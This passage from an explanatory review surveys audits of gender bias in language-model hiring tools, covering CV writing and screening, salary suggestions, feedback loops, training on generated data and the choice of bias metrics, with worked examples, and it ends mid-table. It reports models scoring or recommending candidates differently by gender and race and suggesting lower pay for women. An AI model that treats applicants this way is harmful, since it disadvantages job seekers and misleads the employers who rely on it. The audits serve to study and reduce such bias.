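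A choice between two candidates needs a more careful design, because the model may simply prefer one of the CVs. Rozado (2025), in *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions*, gave 22 models a job description and two CVs from the right profession, one under a woman's first name and one under a man's, and asked which candidate was more suitable. Rozado then swapped the names and asked again. A model that looks only at the CVs picks the same CV both times, so it picks the woman once and the man once. Women's share of all choices is therefore

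50% + ½ × (% of pairs in which the woman won twice − % in which the man won twice)

and a consistent departure from 50 percent must come from the names.

### Audits that found women favoured

All 22 models in Rozado's test, which covered 70 professions, favoured women. Together, the models chose the woman 56.9 percent of the time, which implies that the share of pairs in which the woman won twice was about 14 percentage points higher than the share in which the man did. Adding a field that stated each candidate's gender strengthened the preference.

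The preference almost vanished when the models scored one CV at a time, with women's average score only negligibly higher. The two results are compatible because, when two CVs are about equally good, an extra tenth of a point for the woman barely changes her score but can decide which candidate the model picks. Similarly, a small lead in probability becomes a certainty when a system always picks the most likely output.

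Most of the models also tended to pick whichever candidate came first in the prompt. The first candidate won 63.5 percent of the time, so position mattered about twice as much as gender. This order effect can hide part of a gender preference. If a model automatically picked the first candidate in 27 percent of cases and ignored the order in the rest, the first candidate would win 27 + 73/2 = 63.5 percent of the time, as in Rozado's results. If each gender came first equally often, those automatic choices would split evenly, and women would have to win about 59 percent of the remaining choices to reach 56.9 percent overall. An audit that always listed the woman first would instead exaggerate the preference for women. Manhattan Institute's *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, which follows up this work, also found an order effect and warns that models' selections can be very sensitive to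 the structure of the prompt.

An, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, had models including GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o score about 361,000 CVs with randomly assigned identities. The models scored women higher than men with similar experience, education and skills, but scored Black men lower. At a given cut-off, these differences would change a candidate's chance of being hired by about 1 to 3 percentage points. An audit that compared only women with men would miss the disadvantage for Black men, so VoxDev, in *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), advises employers to consider race and gender together.

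### Audits that found men favoured

Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025), in *Who Gets the Callback?*, tested several mid-sized open models on 332,044 real job adverts, which came from India's National Career Services portal according to eWeek. For each advert, the model had to recommend either a man or an equally qualified woman for an interview. Most models favoured men, especially for better-paid jobs. Women got fewer callbacks in mostly male occupations and more in mostly female ones.

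Ministral, from the French company Mistral, chose the woman 1.4 percent of the time, while Google's Gemma chose her 87.3 percent of the time. Both models were given the same adverts, so the mix of jobs cannot explain the difference. The prompt included no CVs, so only gender distinguished the candidates, which probably exaggerated the skew in the models' choices.

Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested a system that ranks CVs by how close their embeddings are to the embedding of the job description. Changing the name on a CV slightly changes its embedding, which can move the CV up or down the ranking.

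Wilson and Caliskan tested three embedding models on more than 500 publicly available CVs across nine occupations. Men's names had a significant advantage in 14 of the 27 combinations of model and occupation (51.9 percent), and women's names in 3 (11.1 percent). The other 10 showed no significant difference.

Brookings' *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* reports that Black men faced the worst discrimination. An and colleagues found the same, although the two studies' overall results for gender differ. The models' ranking of resumes also depended on how common a name was in their training text, so some of the apparent gender bias may be an effect of rare names.

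### The PNAS study of writing and screening

*Automating inequality?*, by researchers at Bocconi University in Italy, tests what happens when language models evaluate CVs written by language models. *PNAS* published it online on 16 November 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026). The six models were OpenAI's GPT 5.4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, Grok 4.1, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek 3.2, according to Antipov's *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ* (2026). The models wrote 35,280 CVs for 98 occupations in the US labour market, or 60 per model and occupation if divided evenly.

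*Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination* (Elass, 2024) randomly varied the applicant's gender in the prompt and kept everything else the same. Any difference between the women's and men's CVs could therefore come only from the models, whereas in real CVs it could reflect different careers. Elass registered the design in advance, which makes it harder to choose a convenient measure afterwards. The plan included a third group of CVs, written without any information about the applicant's gender.

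In the women's CVs, the models more often emphasized friendliness, helping colleagues and taking on extra duties. Antipov notes that such qualities seldom lead to promotion. The researchers then removed names, pronouns and other direct references to gender and trained a classifier to predict the gender each CV was written for. It was right 81 percent of the time, compared with about half for guessing if the two groups were equally large.

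This is a much stronger signal than Alexander and colleagues found in recommendation letters written by people. After similar replacements, the best average accuracy across women's and men's letters was 57 percent. One likely reason for the gap is that the models were given little information about the applicants except their gender and occupation, so they had to invent the rest. When the models were also given details of education and experience, the differences in content shrank. The 81 percent figure is therefore a poor guide to how easily an employer could guess the gender of a real applicant who had used a model to polish an existing CV.

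In the screening stage, the models scored each applicant's suitability. Women scored about 2.7 percent lower than men in occupations where women are no more than 10 percent of the workforce, and higher by about the same amount in occupations that are more than 80 percent female. The difference almost disappeared across all occupations combined.

Part of the gap came from the wording of the CVs and part from the gender label, because the models could score the same CV differently when the researchers changed the label. If s(text, label) is the score, the whole gap is

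s(woman's text, woman) − s(man's text, man)

and it splits into two parts:

label effect = s(woman's text, woman) − s(woman's text, man)

wording effect = s(woman's text, man) − s(man's text, man)

Suppose a model writes one CV for a woman and another for a man, then scores both. It gives the woman's CV 76 points, or 77 if the same CV is labelled as a man's, and it gives the man's CV 78. The label and the wording each lower the woman's score by one point. Deleting the label before screening would restore only the point lost to the label. A woman who wrote her own CV would avoid the wording penalty but could still lose a point because of the label.

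### How a small score gap affects who gets through

In a simulated hiring process, women were 4.8 percentage points less likely than men to pass the first screening in occupations that were less than 10 percent female. Antipov stresses that the experiments do not show that real employers reject women at this rate.

A gap of 2.7 percent in scores can have such an effect because many applicants score close to the cut-off. Suppose men's scores follow a bell curve with an average of 70 and a standard deviation of 15, and women's scores follow the same curve with an average 2.7 percent lower, at 68.1. With a cut-off of 70, half of the men and about 45 percent of the women pass, a gap of 5 percentage points. A higher cut-off can shrink this gap while reducing women's chances further relative to men's. If only 10 percent of men pass, about 8 percent of women do, so the gap falls to 2 percentage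 points, but women's chances are a fifth lower than men's instead of a tenth.

Equal and opposite gaps in pass rates in different occupations can also leave women worse off overall. Suppose a mostly male job pays $3,000 a month and a mostly female one pays $2,000. For the first job, 50 percent of men and 45 percent of women pass the screening, the figures are reversed for the second, and everyone who passes gets an offer. If 100 women and 100 men apply for each job, both groups receive 95 offers, but the women's offers total $235,000 a month and the men's $240,000, even though the average gap in pass rates is zero. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi found a similar pattern in their audit, where the models tended to recommend women for lower-paid jobs.

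### Pay recommendations

The Bocconi researchers also asked the models to suggest a salary. When the prompt stated the applicant's gender, the models suggested an average of 1.6 percent less for women than for comparable men, or about $79 on a monthly salary of $5,000. In occupations where women's and men's real pay differs most, the gap could reach about $186, or 3.7 percent. Carlos Carrasco Farré, who teaches AI at Toulouse Business School, points out in SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026) that the models' average gap is far below the real pay gap.

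The result partly depended on how the researchers indicated the applicant's gender. When they used a female or male first name instead of stating the gender, five of the six models still suggested lower pay for women in occupations with a large pay gap, while GPT 5.4 suggested higher pay for women.

In 86,000 answers from AI systems, researchers at Harvard and MIT found large differences between the salary negotiation advice for a woman and for a man with the same profile, according to Scripps News' *AI may be shortchanging American women at the negotiating table* (2026). This advice is harder to audit than a hiring decision because a woman who is told that $4,900 is a reasonable request doesn't see what a man would have been told, and her employer may record the lower salary as her own choice. That salary could then be used as an example of market pay for women.

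### Why the audits disagree

Carrasco Farré argues that the Bocconi results explain why earlier studies contradicted each other. If women lose in mostly male jobs and gain in mostly female ones, the overall result depends on which jobs a researcher includes. With gaps of 2.7 percent in each direction, an audit of eight mostly male jobs and two mostly female ones would find women 1.6 percent behind on average, while reversing those numbers would put them 1.6 percent ahead.

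This holds for some of the earlier studies. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi found the same division between occupations. Lippens's 2024 audit of ChatGPT also found it, with gender bias in jobs that are unusual for the candidate's gender, according to the 2026 journal version of Rozado's paper, *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*.

It doesn't work for Rozado's main result. If the preference reversed between occupations, the models should have favoured men in mostly male professions, but they favoured women across the 70 professions. An and colleagues' results were also consistent across different jobs. The audits differ in several other ways that could matter:

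| Audit | What the model did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| An and colleagues | Scored one CV at a time | Women scored higher, Black men lower |
| Rozado | Chose between two CVs | Women favoured by all 22 models |
| Rozado | Scored one CV at a time | Women higher by a negligible amount |
| Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi | Chose between an equally qualified man and woman, without CVs | Men favoured by most models |
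| Wilson and Caliskan | Ranked CVs by similarity to a job description | Men favoured in 14 of 27 cases, women in 3 |
| Bocconi study | Scored CVs that models had written | Almost no average gap, but women lower in mostly male jobs and higher in mostly female ones |

The studies disagree partly because they put the question to models in different forms. When Rozado's models scored one CV at a time, the average gender gap was negligible, as in the Bocconi study. The models showed a large preference for women only when they had to choose between candidates. But models do not always favour women when made to choose, since most of Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi's models chose men.

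Differences between the models tested probably explain more of the difference between the studies' results. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi tested smaller open models, which ranged from almost never choosing the woman to usually choosing her, while Rozado tested leading models. Developers also post-train their models differently, and post-training can strengthen a preference for women.

In a December 2024 talk, the Bocconi team (Elass, Gauthier and colleagues, 2024) reported that leading models discriminated against women, and more so when models both wrote and screened the applications. The team's 2026 study, which used newer models, found an average gap near zero. The change in models may explain the difference, but the team may also have changed its prompts or calculations.

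Researchers could separate these explanations by testing the same models on the same CVs and occupations in two ways, once scoring each candidate alone and once choosing between two candidates. The test should also compare names with stated genders, since GPT 5.4's salary suggestions depended on whether it was given a name or a stated gender.

Carrasco Farré also says that an AI system may look fair on average without being fair in any particular occupation. The figures support this for the most segregated occupations but provide little evidence about those with a more even balance of women and men. Based on the results, Carrasco Farré and the Bocconi researchers recommend auditing hiring systems one occupation at a time. In the European Union, where the AI Act classes recruitment systems as high-risk, a system that disadvantages women in engineering and men in nursing could pass an audit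 based on averages.

Auditing each occupation separately takes a lot of data. With 30 women's and 30 men's CVs for one job, and the same spread of scores as in the bell-curve example, the margin of error would be about 7.6 points either way, while the gap was only 1.9 points. An auditor could narrow the margin by collecting many more CVs, grouping similar occupations or scoring every CV under both gender labels.

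### Telling a model to be fair

In the Bocconi study, adding a request for gender neutrality to the prompt, as an employer might do to remove the bias, had almost no effect. When the prompt asked for women to be favoured, their scores rose by more than 20 percent, regardless of occupation.

The second instruction could do more harm than the original bias. In the bell-curve example, raising women's average to 20 percent above men's would let about 82 percent of women through a cut-off that half of the men pass. It would also widen the gap in mostly female occupations, where the models already scored men lower. An instruction that shifts women's scores in the same direction in every occupation cannot correct a bias that favors men in some occupations and women in others.

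More detailed information about applicants reduced the stereotyped wording in the CVs, but the bias in scoring remained. Bot Mutiny suggests that concrete details make the writing tool less likely to invent a generic profile, and advises applicants to check which parts of their experience the draft emphasises.

Another option is to mask demographic information, including gender, as the Manhattan Institute report recommends. When Rozado replaced the names with "Candidate A" and "Candidate B" and assigned each label equally often to women and men, the models chose both genders equally often. Several models preferred "Candidate A", so neutral labels can introduce a new bias if an employer assigns them carelessly.

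Rozado's test may overstate how well masking works in practice, because each CV appeared under both a woman's and a man's name, so the rest of the text could not favour one gender. The CVs in the Bocconi study still carried clear gender cues after the researchers removed the names. Masking should therefore work best when the model reacts to the name itself, as the human evaluators in Avery and colleagues' experiment seem to have done.

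*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) reports that instructions against bias can fail in realistic settings even when they work in simple tests. Earlier work had suggested that such instructions could remove bias from hiring decisions. Karvonen and Marks added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, and a demand to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percent in both commercial and open models, despite the instructions.

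Where gaps appeared, they favoured women over men and Black candidates over white ones. This supports Rozado's finding in a different task, deciding whether to interview a candidate, and makes it less likely that the preference for women comes only from forcing the models to choose between two people. An employer would not have found the bias by reading the models' written reasoning.

### Editing gender inside the model

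Karvonen and Marks also tried to remove the bias by changing the model's activations, the numbers it computes while reading a CV. They used a simple set of artificial examples to find the directions in these activations that correspond to gender and race. This resembles Bolukbasi and colleagues' gender direction, but the edit is made while the model runs and doesn't change its parameters.

Let h be the model's activations at one point and g the gender direction, with length 1. Let m be the midpoint between the average positions of women and men along g. The edit, known as affine concept editing, is

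new h = h − (h · g) g + m g

The first subtraction removes the gender component, as in the older method. The last term replaces it with the same middle value for every candidate. If women average 3 along this direction and men average 1, that value is 2. Setting the component to zero instead could disrupt the model's other judgements, because zero would be outside the normal range for either gender.

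The edit reduced the gaps to below 2.5 percent in every case and usually below 1 percent, while largely preserving the models' general performance. The directions worked on realistic hiring prompts even though they came from much simpler examples. Measuring the decisions themselves is more directly useful than testing whether a classifier can still detect gender in the activations, though some gender information may remain after the edit.

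The method also corrects only how the model evaluates a candidate. If a model has already emphasized helping colleagues in a woman's CV and leading them in a man's, an evaluator that ignores gender completely could still prefer the man's because the two CVs describe different experience. Employers who use a commercial model over the internet usually can't edit its activations, so they depend on the developer to do it.

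## How outputs feed back into society and later models

Editing a hiring model's activations can make its next decision fairer, but it does not undo the effects of earlier outputs on people and records. In a feedback loop, a system's outputs change the people or data that it or a later system learns from. Gender bias can pass through three such loops. In a belief loop, outputs change what people think about women and men, and those people then hire, write and upload photographs. In a decision loop, a system's decisions affect the data its owner collects next. In a training loop, one model's text and pictures become part of another model's training set.

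Researchers have observed parts of these loops in the world, but they have studied complete loops mainly through experiments and simulations.

### Search results and beliefs about jobs

Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022) studied two links of the belief loop in *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*. They searched Google Images for "person" in each country's main language, in samples of 37 and 52 countries. The results tended to show a higher share of men for countries with more gender inequality.

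The researchers then ran experiments with 395 people to test whether such results affect beliefs. Participants guessed whether a man or a woman was more likely to do various unfamiliar jobs, such as peruker (wigmaker), and then saw pictures of people in those jobs. Some saw pictures in which about 90 percent of the people were men, as in the results for some very unequal countries, and others saw pictures in which about half were. Participants initially thought a man was more likely to do the jobs. Those who saw the balanced pictures reversed their view, while those who saw mostly men kept it. People who saw the balanced pictures were also more likely to choose a woman for a job, according to the World Economic Forum (2022).

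The mostly male pictures therefore preserved a belief that participants already held. The balanced pictures may have had such a strong effect because participants knew almost nothing about the jobs. The average effect was small in the experiment by Guilbeault and colleagues, which included better-known occupations.

Vlasceanu and Amodio say their results suggest "a cycle of bias propagation between society, AI, and users". Their comparison of countries is real-world evidence that search results reflect inequality, but it is only a correlation, and differences in language or in the photographs people upload could explain part of it. The evidence that search results affect beliefs and hiring choices comes from experiments. They did not test the last link in this study, from changed beliefs back to real jobs and new photographs.

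### Learning a bias from a model

*How human-AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) tested more of the loop in experiments with 1,401 people. In one, participants judged whether sets of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy on average. They chose "sad" about 53 percent of the time, and an image classifier trained on their answers chose it about 65 percent of the time. Other people who then worked with the classifier became more likely to answer "sad". The increase was larger than when people interacted with other people.

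Another experiment did look at gender, along with race. Participants saw pictures of six people of different races and genders and chose the one they thought most likely to be a financial manager. Some participants also saw pictures of financial managers made by the image generator Stable Diffusion, mostly of white men. They chose a white man about 32 percent of the time before seeing the generated pictures and about 38 percent afterwards. A control group that saw abstract patterns instead showed no such rise.

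The result mixes gender with race, so it cannot show how much of the change applied to men in general. It also measures choices made shortly after people saw the pictures, so showing a lasting effect on hiring would require a longer study.

### Names and voices that designers choose

People also react to a system's apparent gender. Designers create this impression by giving an assistant a name, voice or face. In a 2026 experiment at the University of Limerick, people paid a female-presenting AI agent about 10 percent less for identical work.

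*AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation* (2025) tested how a partner's label alone affects cooperation. Its 402 participants played the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate. Both do fairly well if they cooperate, but a player does best by defecting against a partner who cooperates. The researchers labelled each partner as a human or an AI, and as male, female, non-binary or gender-neutral.

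Players can defect to exploit a partner they expect to cooperate, or because they don't trust the partner to cooperate. According to LMU Munich, people exploited female-labelled AI and distrusted male-labelled AI about as much as they did humans with the same labels, though they exploited female-labelled AI more often than they exploited women.

In cases like these, the gender difference is in how users behave. A paired audit of the underlying model could find no difference, because the model does the same work under either name. Users respond to the designer's cue based on their expectations about women and men. A company can change the cue without retraining the model, though users may still infer a gender from the way the assistant writes.

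Users' reactions could also start a feedback loop. If a company treats payments or ratings as a measure of quality, it will rate the female-presenting agent as worse and may train later versions to behave less like it. The experiments did not test this.

### Decisions that change the next data

A firm has performance data only on the people it hires, so a model that wrongly gives women low scores also limits the evidence that could correct the mistake.

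*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) develops a mathematical theory of predictions that change the outcomes they predict. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default charges the applicant more interest, which makes default more likely. This is a different idea from gender performativity, despite the similar name.

Let θ stand for a model's parameters, and D(θ) for the data that result from using that model. A developer who keeps retraining on the latest data follows this rule:

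θₜ₊₁ = the θ with the lowest average loss on data from D(θₜ)

A model is at a stable point if retraining would return the same model. In other words, it is the best model for the data that it produces:

θ* = the θ with the lowest average loss on data from D(θ*)

A stable point can be accurate and still preserve or widen a gender gap. Suppose a firm predicts which recruits will do well and gives more support to those with higher scores. Without any predictions, 60 percent of the men and 40 percent of the women would do well, perhaps because managers already support men more. Let x be 1 for a man and −1 for a woman. Adapting a formula that Perdomo and colleagues use for a biased coin, the prediction and the true probability are

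prediction = ½ + θx

true probability = ½ + 0.1x + 0.3θx

The last term is the effect of the prediction. The first model learns from the old records, so θ is 0.1 and the model predicts 60 percent for men and 40 percent for women. Once the firm acts on those scores, 63 percent of men and 37 percent of women do well. The next model learns from the new figures, and acting on its predictions widens the gap again. The rates settle at about 64 and 36 percent. By then the predictions are accurate, but the gap has grown from 20 points to almost 29.

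A firm that minimized its loss while accounting for its own influence would disadvantage women even more. In this example, the loss is lowest when θ is 0.25, compared with 0.14 at the stable point, and the gap at that value is 35 points. More extreme outcomes are easier to predict, so the firm lowers its loss by making them more extreme.

Retraining can also correct a mistake. If women and men would do equally well without predictions, the 0.1x term disappears. If a model then wrongly predicts 60 and 40 percent, the outcomes are 53 and 47 percent. A model retrained on those outcomes predicts 53 and 47 percent, and the gap in outcomes falls below 2 points. Whether the loop widens a gap therefore depends on the difference that existed before the predictions and on how strongly people react to them.

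### When retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable point under three conditions. The loss must be strongly convex, which means it curves upwards at least as sharply as a bowl of a certain steepness. It must also be smooth, so that its slope never changes abruptly. Finally, the data must not react too strongly to the model. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, gives this last condition as

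ε < γ / β

Here ε limits how far the data can shift when the parameters change by a given amount. γ measures how sharply the loss curves, and β limits how quickly the loss's slope can change as the data or parameters change. If the condition holds, each round of retraining brings the model closer to the stable point. If any of the three conditions fails, the theorem does not guarantee this. The losses of large neural networks are generally not strongly convex, so the guarantee does not cover most of what people now call AI.

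Convergence also doesn't show that a model is good. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives a case in which the only stable point has the highest possible loss once the model's effect on the data is included. This can happen even when ε is small enough for retraining to converge, so a developer who sees the parameters stop changing could have the worst model available.

The theory also assumes that the data depend only on the current model. In hiring, earlier models affect the data too. If a firm rejects a woman for a first job, she has less experience when she applies for the next one, even if the firm has since replaced its model.

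There is little real-world evidence of such feedback loops. *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018) describes research on how one could arise in predictive policing, where police find more crime in the places a model sends them. But it notes that the systems are mostly proprietary, so it was unclear whether any in use learned from arrest data. A loop involving gender could plausibly arise in job adverts. If few women see an advert for mechanics, the platform gets few chances to learn that women would click on it. Global Witness measured who saw such adverts, but not how the platform's predictions changed afterwards.

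### Stereotypes from a model's own experience

A language model can also develop a bias during a task, without retraining. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, using a hiring game designed for people. They invented four groups called Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. The groups were not genders, so the study did not test how models treat women and men.

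The player fills a job in each of 40 rounds by choosing one of four applicants, one from each group, and then learns whether that person succeeded. The jobs fall into four classes, represented by doctors, lawyers, childcare aides and janitors. Every applicant has a 90 percent chance of success in every job, but the player does not know this.

Because success is so common, the first Tufa doctor will probably do well. A player who then keeps hiring Tufa doctors never finds out that the others would have done equally well. To measure the result, the researchers calculated how concentrated each group was in particular classes of job. If p is the share of a group's jobs in each class, then

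stratification = 2 − average over groups of H(p), where H(p) = −Σ p log₂ p

The score is 0 if every group is spread evenly over the four classes and 2 if each group works in only one class. A group split evenly between two classes would score 1.

| Player | Stratification |
|---|---|
| Random assignment | 0.25 |
| People | 0.84 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, with written reasoning | 0.89 |
| Average of the leading models tested | 1.39 |
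| Claude Sonnet 4, answering directly | 1.79 |
| OpenAI o3 | 1.83 |

(Random assignment scores above 0 because 40 hires rarely spread out perfectly.)

The groups that ended up in each class of job differed from run to run, which suggests that the models learned the stereotypes during the game rather than from their training text. Newer and larger models stratified more than their predecessors, and models that scored better on BBQ, the bias test whose questions give too little information to answer, also tended to stratify more. Models answer BBQ's questions one at a time, so the test gives them no experience from which to develop a new bias.

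Written reasoning made little difference, and a higher temperature did not reliably help. Asking the model to aim for diversity as well as successful hires worked best, partly because every applicant was equally likely to succeed. Hiring only Tufa doctors therefore did not reduce the player's chance of success, and a player told only to maximise success had no reason to stop. Wu and colleagues found similar behaviour when models assigned refugees to cities and conscripts to military camps.

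These are simulations with invented groups, but an agent that screens applicants and remembers how earlier hires turned out would face a similar problem. When judging real women and men, it would also start with the gender associations in its training text. The game cannot show whether experience would strengthen those associations or correct them.

### Training on a model's own outputs

A model can amplify a gender imbalance in its training data before its outputs are used to train later models. Suppose women are 30 percent of the surgeons in a training set, and a model learns this share exactly. If it then generates text about surgeons at a temperature of 0.5, the shares of women and men are squared and rescaled to total 100 percent. Women are then only 15.5 percent of the surgeons in the outputs.

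For the next training set, developers take half of the material from these outputs and half from people, whose material still contains 30 percent women. Women's share becomes ½ × 30 + ½ × 15.5, or about 23 percent. The developers train a new model on this set and repeat the process:

| Training set | Women in the set, half generated | Women in the resulting model's outputs | Women in the set if all new material is generated |
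|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30% | 16% | 30% |
| Second | 23% | 8% | 16% |
| Third | 19% | 5% | 3% |
| Fourth | 18% | 4% | 0.1% |
| After many rounds | 17% | 4% | 0% |

The share of women stops falling at about 17 percent because of the human material, without which it would fall toward zero. At a temperature of 1, the share would stay at 30 percent with or without human material, because the outputs would match the training set. In a job that starts with 70 percent women, the share would rise by the same amount, to 83 percent.

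In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2023) found this pattern in an experiment with real photographs, using the same kind of activity-labelling system as Zhao and colleagues. They started with 50,000 labelled pictures and added 5,000 in each round. The current model labelled either half or 80 percent of the new pictures, and they then retrained it on the whole collection.

For activities that already leaned female, 70 percent of the original labels were female. The first model predicted female labels about 90 percent of the time. After 16 rounds, this rose to 95 percent when the model labelled half of the new pictures and 97 percent when it labelled 80 percent of them. Most of the increase came before any feedback, when the first model chose the most likely label, and feedback added another 5 to 7 points. Labels for activities that leaned male also became more male.

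Taori and Hashimoto also proved a limit on how far such a loop can go. If each round adds m examples labelled by people and k labelled by the model, the bias can grow to at most

(m + k) / m × the first model's error

The proof requires, among other things, that the training method continue to match its data about as closely in later rounds. When people supply half of the labels, the limit is twice the first error. That limit is useful for a model that nearly matches its training data. It was not useful for this model because the first error was 20 points, which put the limit at 40 points, and the original share was only 30 points below 100 percent.

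They advise making outputs resemble random samples from the training data. In a text experiment that measured repetition instead of gender, the average number of quotation marks rose from 2.5 to 5.7 when the model searched for highly likely sentences, but only from 0.4 to 0.6 when it sampled words.

### Bias before or after the model breaks down

Repeated training on generated material can also cause model collapse, in which a model gradually loses the rarer parts of its original data and its outputs deteriorate. In *Fairness Feedback Loops*, Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) trained chains of image generators together with classifiers. Each generator was trained on the previous generator's images, and each classifier on the previous classifier's labels.

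One chain started with CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which the classifiers had to predict attractiveness. The gender group that the researchers call minoritized eventually fell to 0 percent of the generated pictures. But this was part of a general breakdown, since the pictures were no longer useful for training after one to five generations. Pictures generated from FairFace, a more balanced set of faces, kept their balance of classes and groups even as they deteriorated.

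A developer could miss such changes by testing each classifier against labels from its predecessor. In the chains of classifiers, these tests made accuracy look close to 100 percent and the gap in error rates look close to zero, because each model had reproduced the mistakes of the one before it. Tests against the original data revealed the decline. Adding original pictures to each training set slowed it, and choosing balanced batches of generated pictures often reduced the gaps between groups.

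Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, looked for bias that grows before a model visibly breaks down. They trained a small language model on 27,752 human-written biographies, spread evenly over 28 professions. The model then wrote biographies and trained on them, repeating this for five rounds. In one version it continued the openings of real biographies, and in the other it wrote whole biographies after seeing three examples.

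After each round, the model had to identify people's professions from real biographies. The gap score in the table summarises the differences between women's and men's true positive rates. MMLU is a general knowledge test on which guessing scores about 25 percent.

| Round | Continued openings: gap score | MMLU | Whole biographies: gap score | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before generated text | 13.2 | 42.1% | 13.2 | 42.1% |
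| 1 | 15.8 | 42.0% | 16.4 | 40.6% |
| 2 | 15.4 | 39.5% | 18.8 | 38.8% |
| 3 | 15.9 | 35.5% | 15.6 | 29.2% |
| 4 | 20.4 | 33.8% | 13.9 | 26.9% |
| 5 | 19.4 | 32.1% | 13.5 | 24.6% |

Proskurina and colleagues conclude that fairness consistently deteriorates before general performance does. The first round fits this, since the gap rose while the MMLU score barely changed. But in the version with continued openings, the gap's largest jump came after the MMLU score had already fallen, and in the other version the gap returned almost to where it began. They also note that the models became better at predicting text, but they measured this on each round's own training text, which can become easier to predict when a model has written it.

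Better support comes from a variant in which every round restarted from the model trained on human biographies. After five rounds, the gap scores were 17.9 and 18.9, while MMLU had fallen only to 39 and 37 percent. The scores still moved up and down between rounds. All these results come from one model with half a billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

### Generated text on the web

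AI-generated text has reached the places where developers collect training data. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran AI-detection software on 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl and corrected the results for the software's errors. They estimate that about 24 percent of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share had been growing by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year over the previous two years.

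The share of generated pages was 11.6 percent on the most central websites and 27.5 percent on the least central, as measured by the links between sites. Developers who prefer well-connected sites would therefore collect less generated text. If 24 percent of the training set in the surgeon example were generated, women's share would settle at about 25 percent instead of 17. This estimate probably still overstates the effect, because some of the pages that Visokay and colleagues counted contain human writing that a model only edited.

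The direction of the effect is also uncertain. The surgeon example assumes that a model exaggerates the majority in its training data, but post-trained models often write about more women than that data would suggest. Stories like those Chen and colleagues collected could raise women's share in later training sets, including for jobs such as nursing where women are already the majority. Visokay and colleagues did not measure gender, so we cannot tell from their figures which effect is stronger on the web.

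## How the choice of test affects the bias that is found

A bias score depends on what researchers compare, which baseline they use and what task they give the model. For example, extra stories about women in later training data would count as more bias by some standards and less by others.

### Which baseline

Suppose women hold 20 percent of the jobs in an occupation, and three models write stories about it.

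| | Women's share of the stories | Gap from an equal split | Gap from the workforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 0 points | 30 points too many |
| Model B | 20% | 30 points too few | 0 points |
| Model C | 35% | 15 points too few | 15 points too many |

Model A is unbiased when compared with an equal split between women and men, but heavily skewed towards women when compared with labour statistics. Model B matches labour statistics, so it is heavily skewed towards men by the equal-split standard. A researcher could use the same stories from Model C to report a bias against women by the equal-split standard or in favour of them by labour statistics.

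The right baseline depends on the purpose. Labour statistics suit a model meant to invent a realistic sample of workers, while a publisher of children's books might prefer an equal split. *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025) uses US labour statistics for 41 occupations and fits a line that predicts a group's share of a model's invented workers in an occupation from its real share. A slope above 1 means that the model exaggerates the differences between occupations, and a slope below 1 means that it flattens them. A model that made half of its workers women in every job would have a slope of 0. *Anchoring LLM Gender Bias to Human Baselines* (2026) instead compares six models with published survey figures from people. This baseline also involves a choice, because the survey left out mainland China and the audit used Hong Kong instead.

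Emotions have no official statistics to compare a model's answers against. Herbert, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models*, took 1,000 written descriptions of people in photographs and made versions that differed only in the person's gender. Six models then picked, from a list of 26, the emotions each person was most likely to feel. The researchers call a model unbiased if it assigns each emotion equally often to women and men. They justify this standard by saying that nobody knows the true distribution of emotions by gender and that an equal split is a clear and consistent yardstick. They do not claim that women and men express emotions equally often.

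An equal split is easier to defend here than for occupations, because the two descriptions in each pair differ only in gender. But a model could pass by treating every description as if it were about a woman. Herbert and colleagues trained one copy of a model on 200 descriptions of women and another on 200 descriptions of men, then gave both the same 1,000 descriptions with gender removed. The copy trained on descriptions of women chose "suffering" 79 times, compared with 20 times for the other copy.

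The main results also depend on whether significant differences are counted per model or across all tests. Three of the six models had a significant gender difference for at least one emotion, which the researchers treat as evidence of bias. But across all models and emotions, only 4 of 155 tests were significant at the 5 percent level, and chance alone would produce about 8. The results are therefore compatible with no bias, but they don't rule out a small one, because the researchers' test ignores that the descriptions come in matched pairs, which makes it less sensitive.

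### Which formula

*Dissecting Bias in LLMs* (2025) notes that no measure of gender bias in language models is universally accepted, and tries two. One subtracts the probability of female words from that of male words, and the other uses the probability of male words alone. If model A gives male and female words 30 percent each, and model B gives them 20 and 5 percent, the first measure scores A at 0 and B at 0.15, while the second scores A at 0.30 and B at 0.20. B is therefore more biased than A by the first measure but less biased by the second.

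Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Language Models*, use three formulas that separate different kinds of gender difference. For each occupation, let m be the share of outputs about men and f the share about women:

neutrality = average of |m − f|

skew = average of (m − f)

stereotype = average of (share that fits the stereotype − share that goes against it)

A score of 0 is best on all three. Here is how they would rate three models that write only about carpenters and nurses:

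| | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
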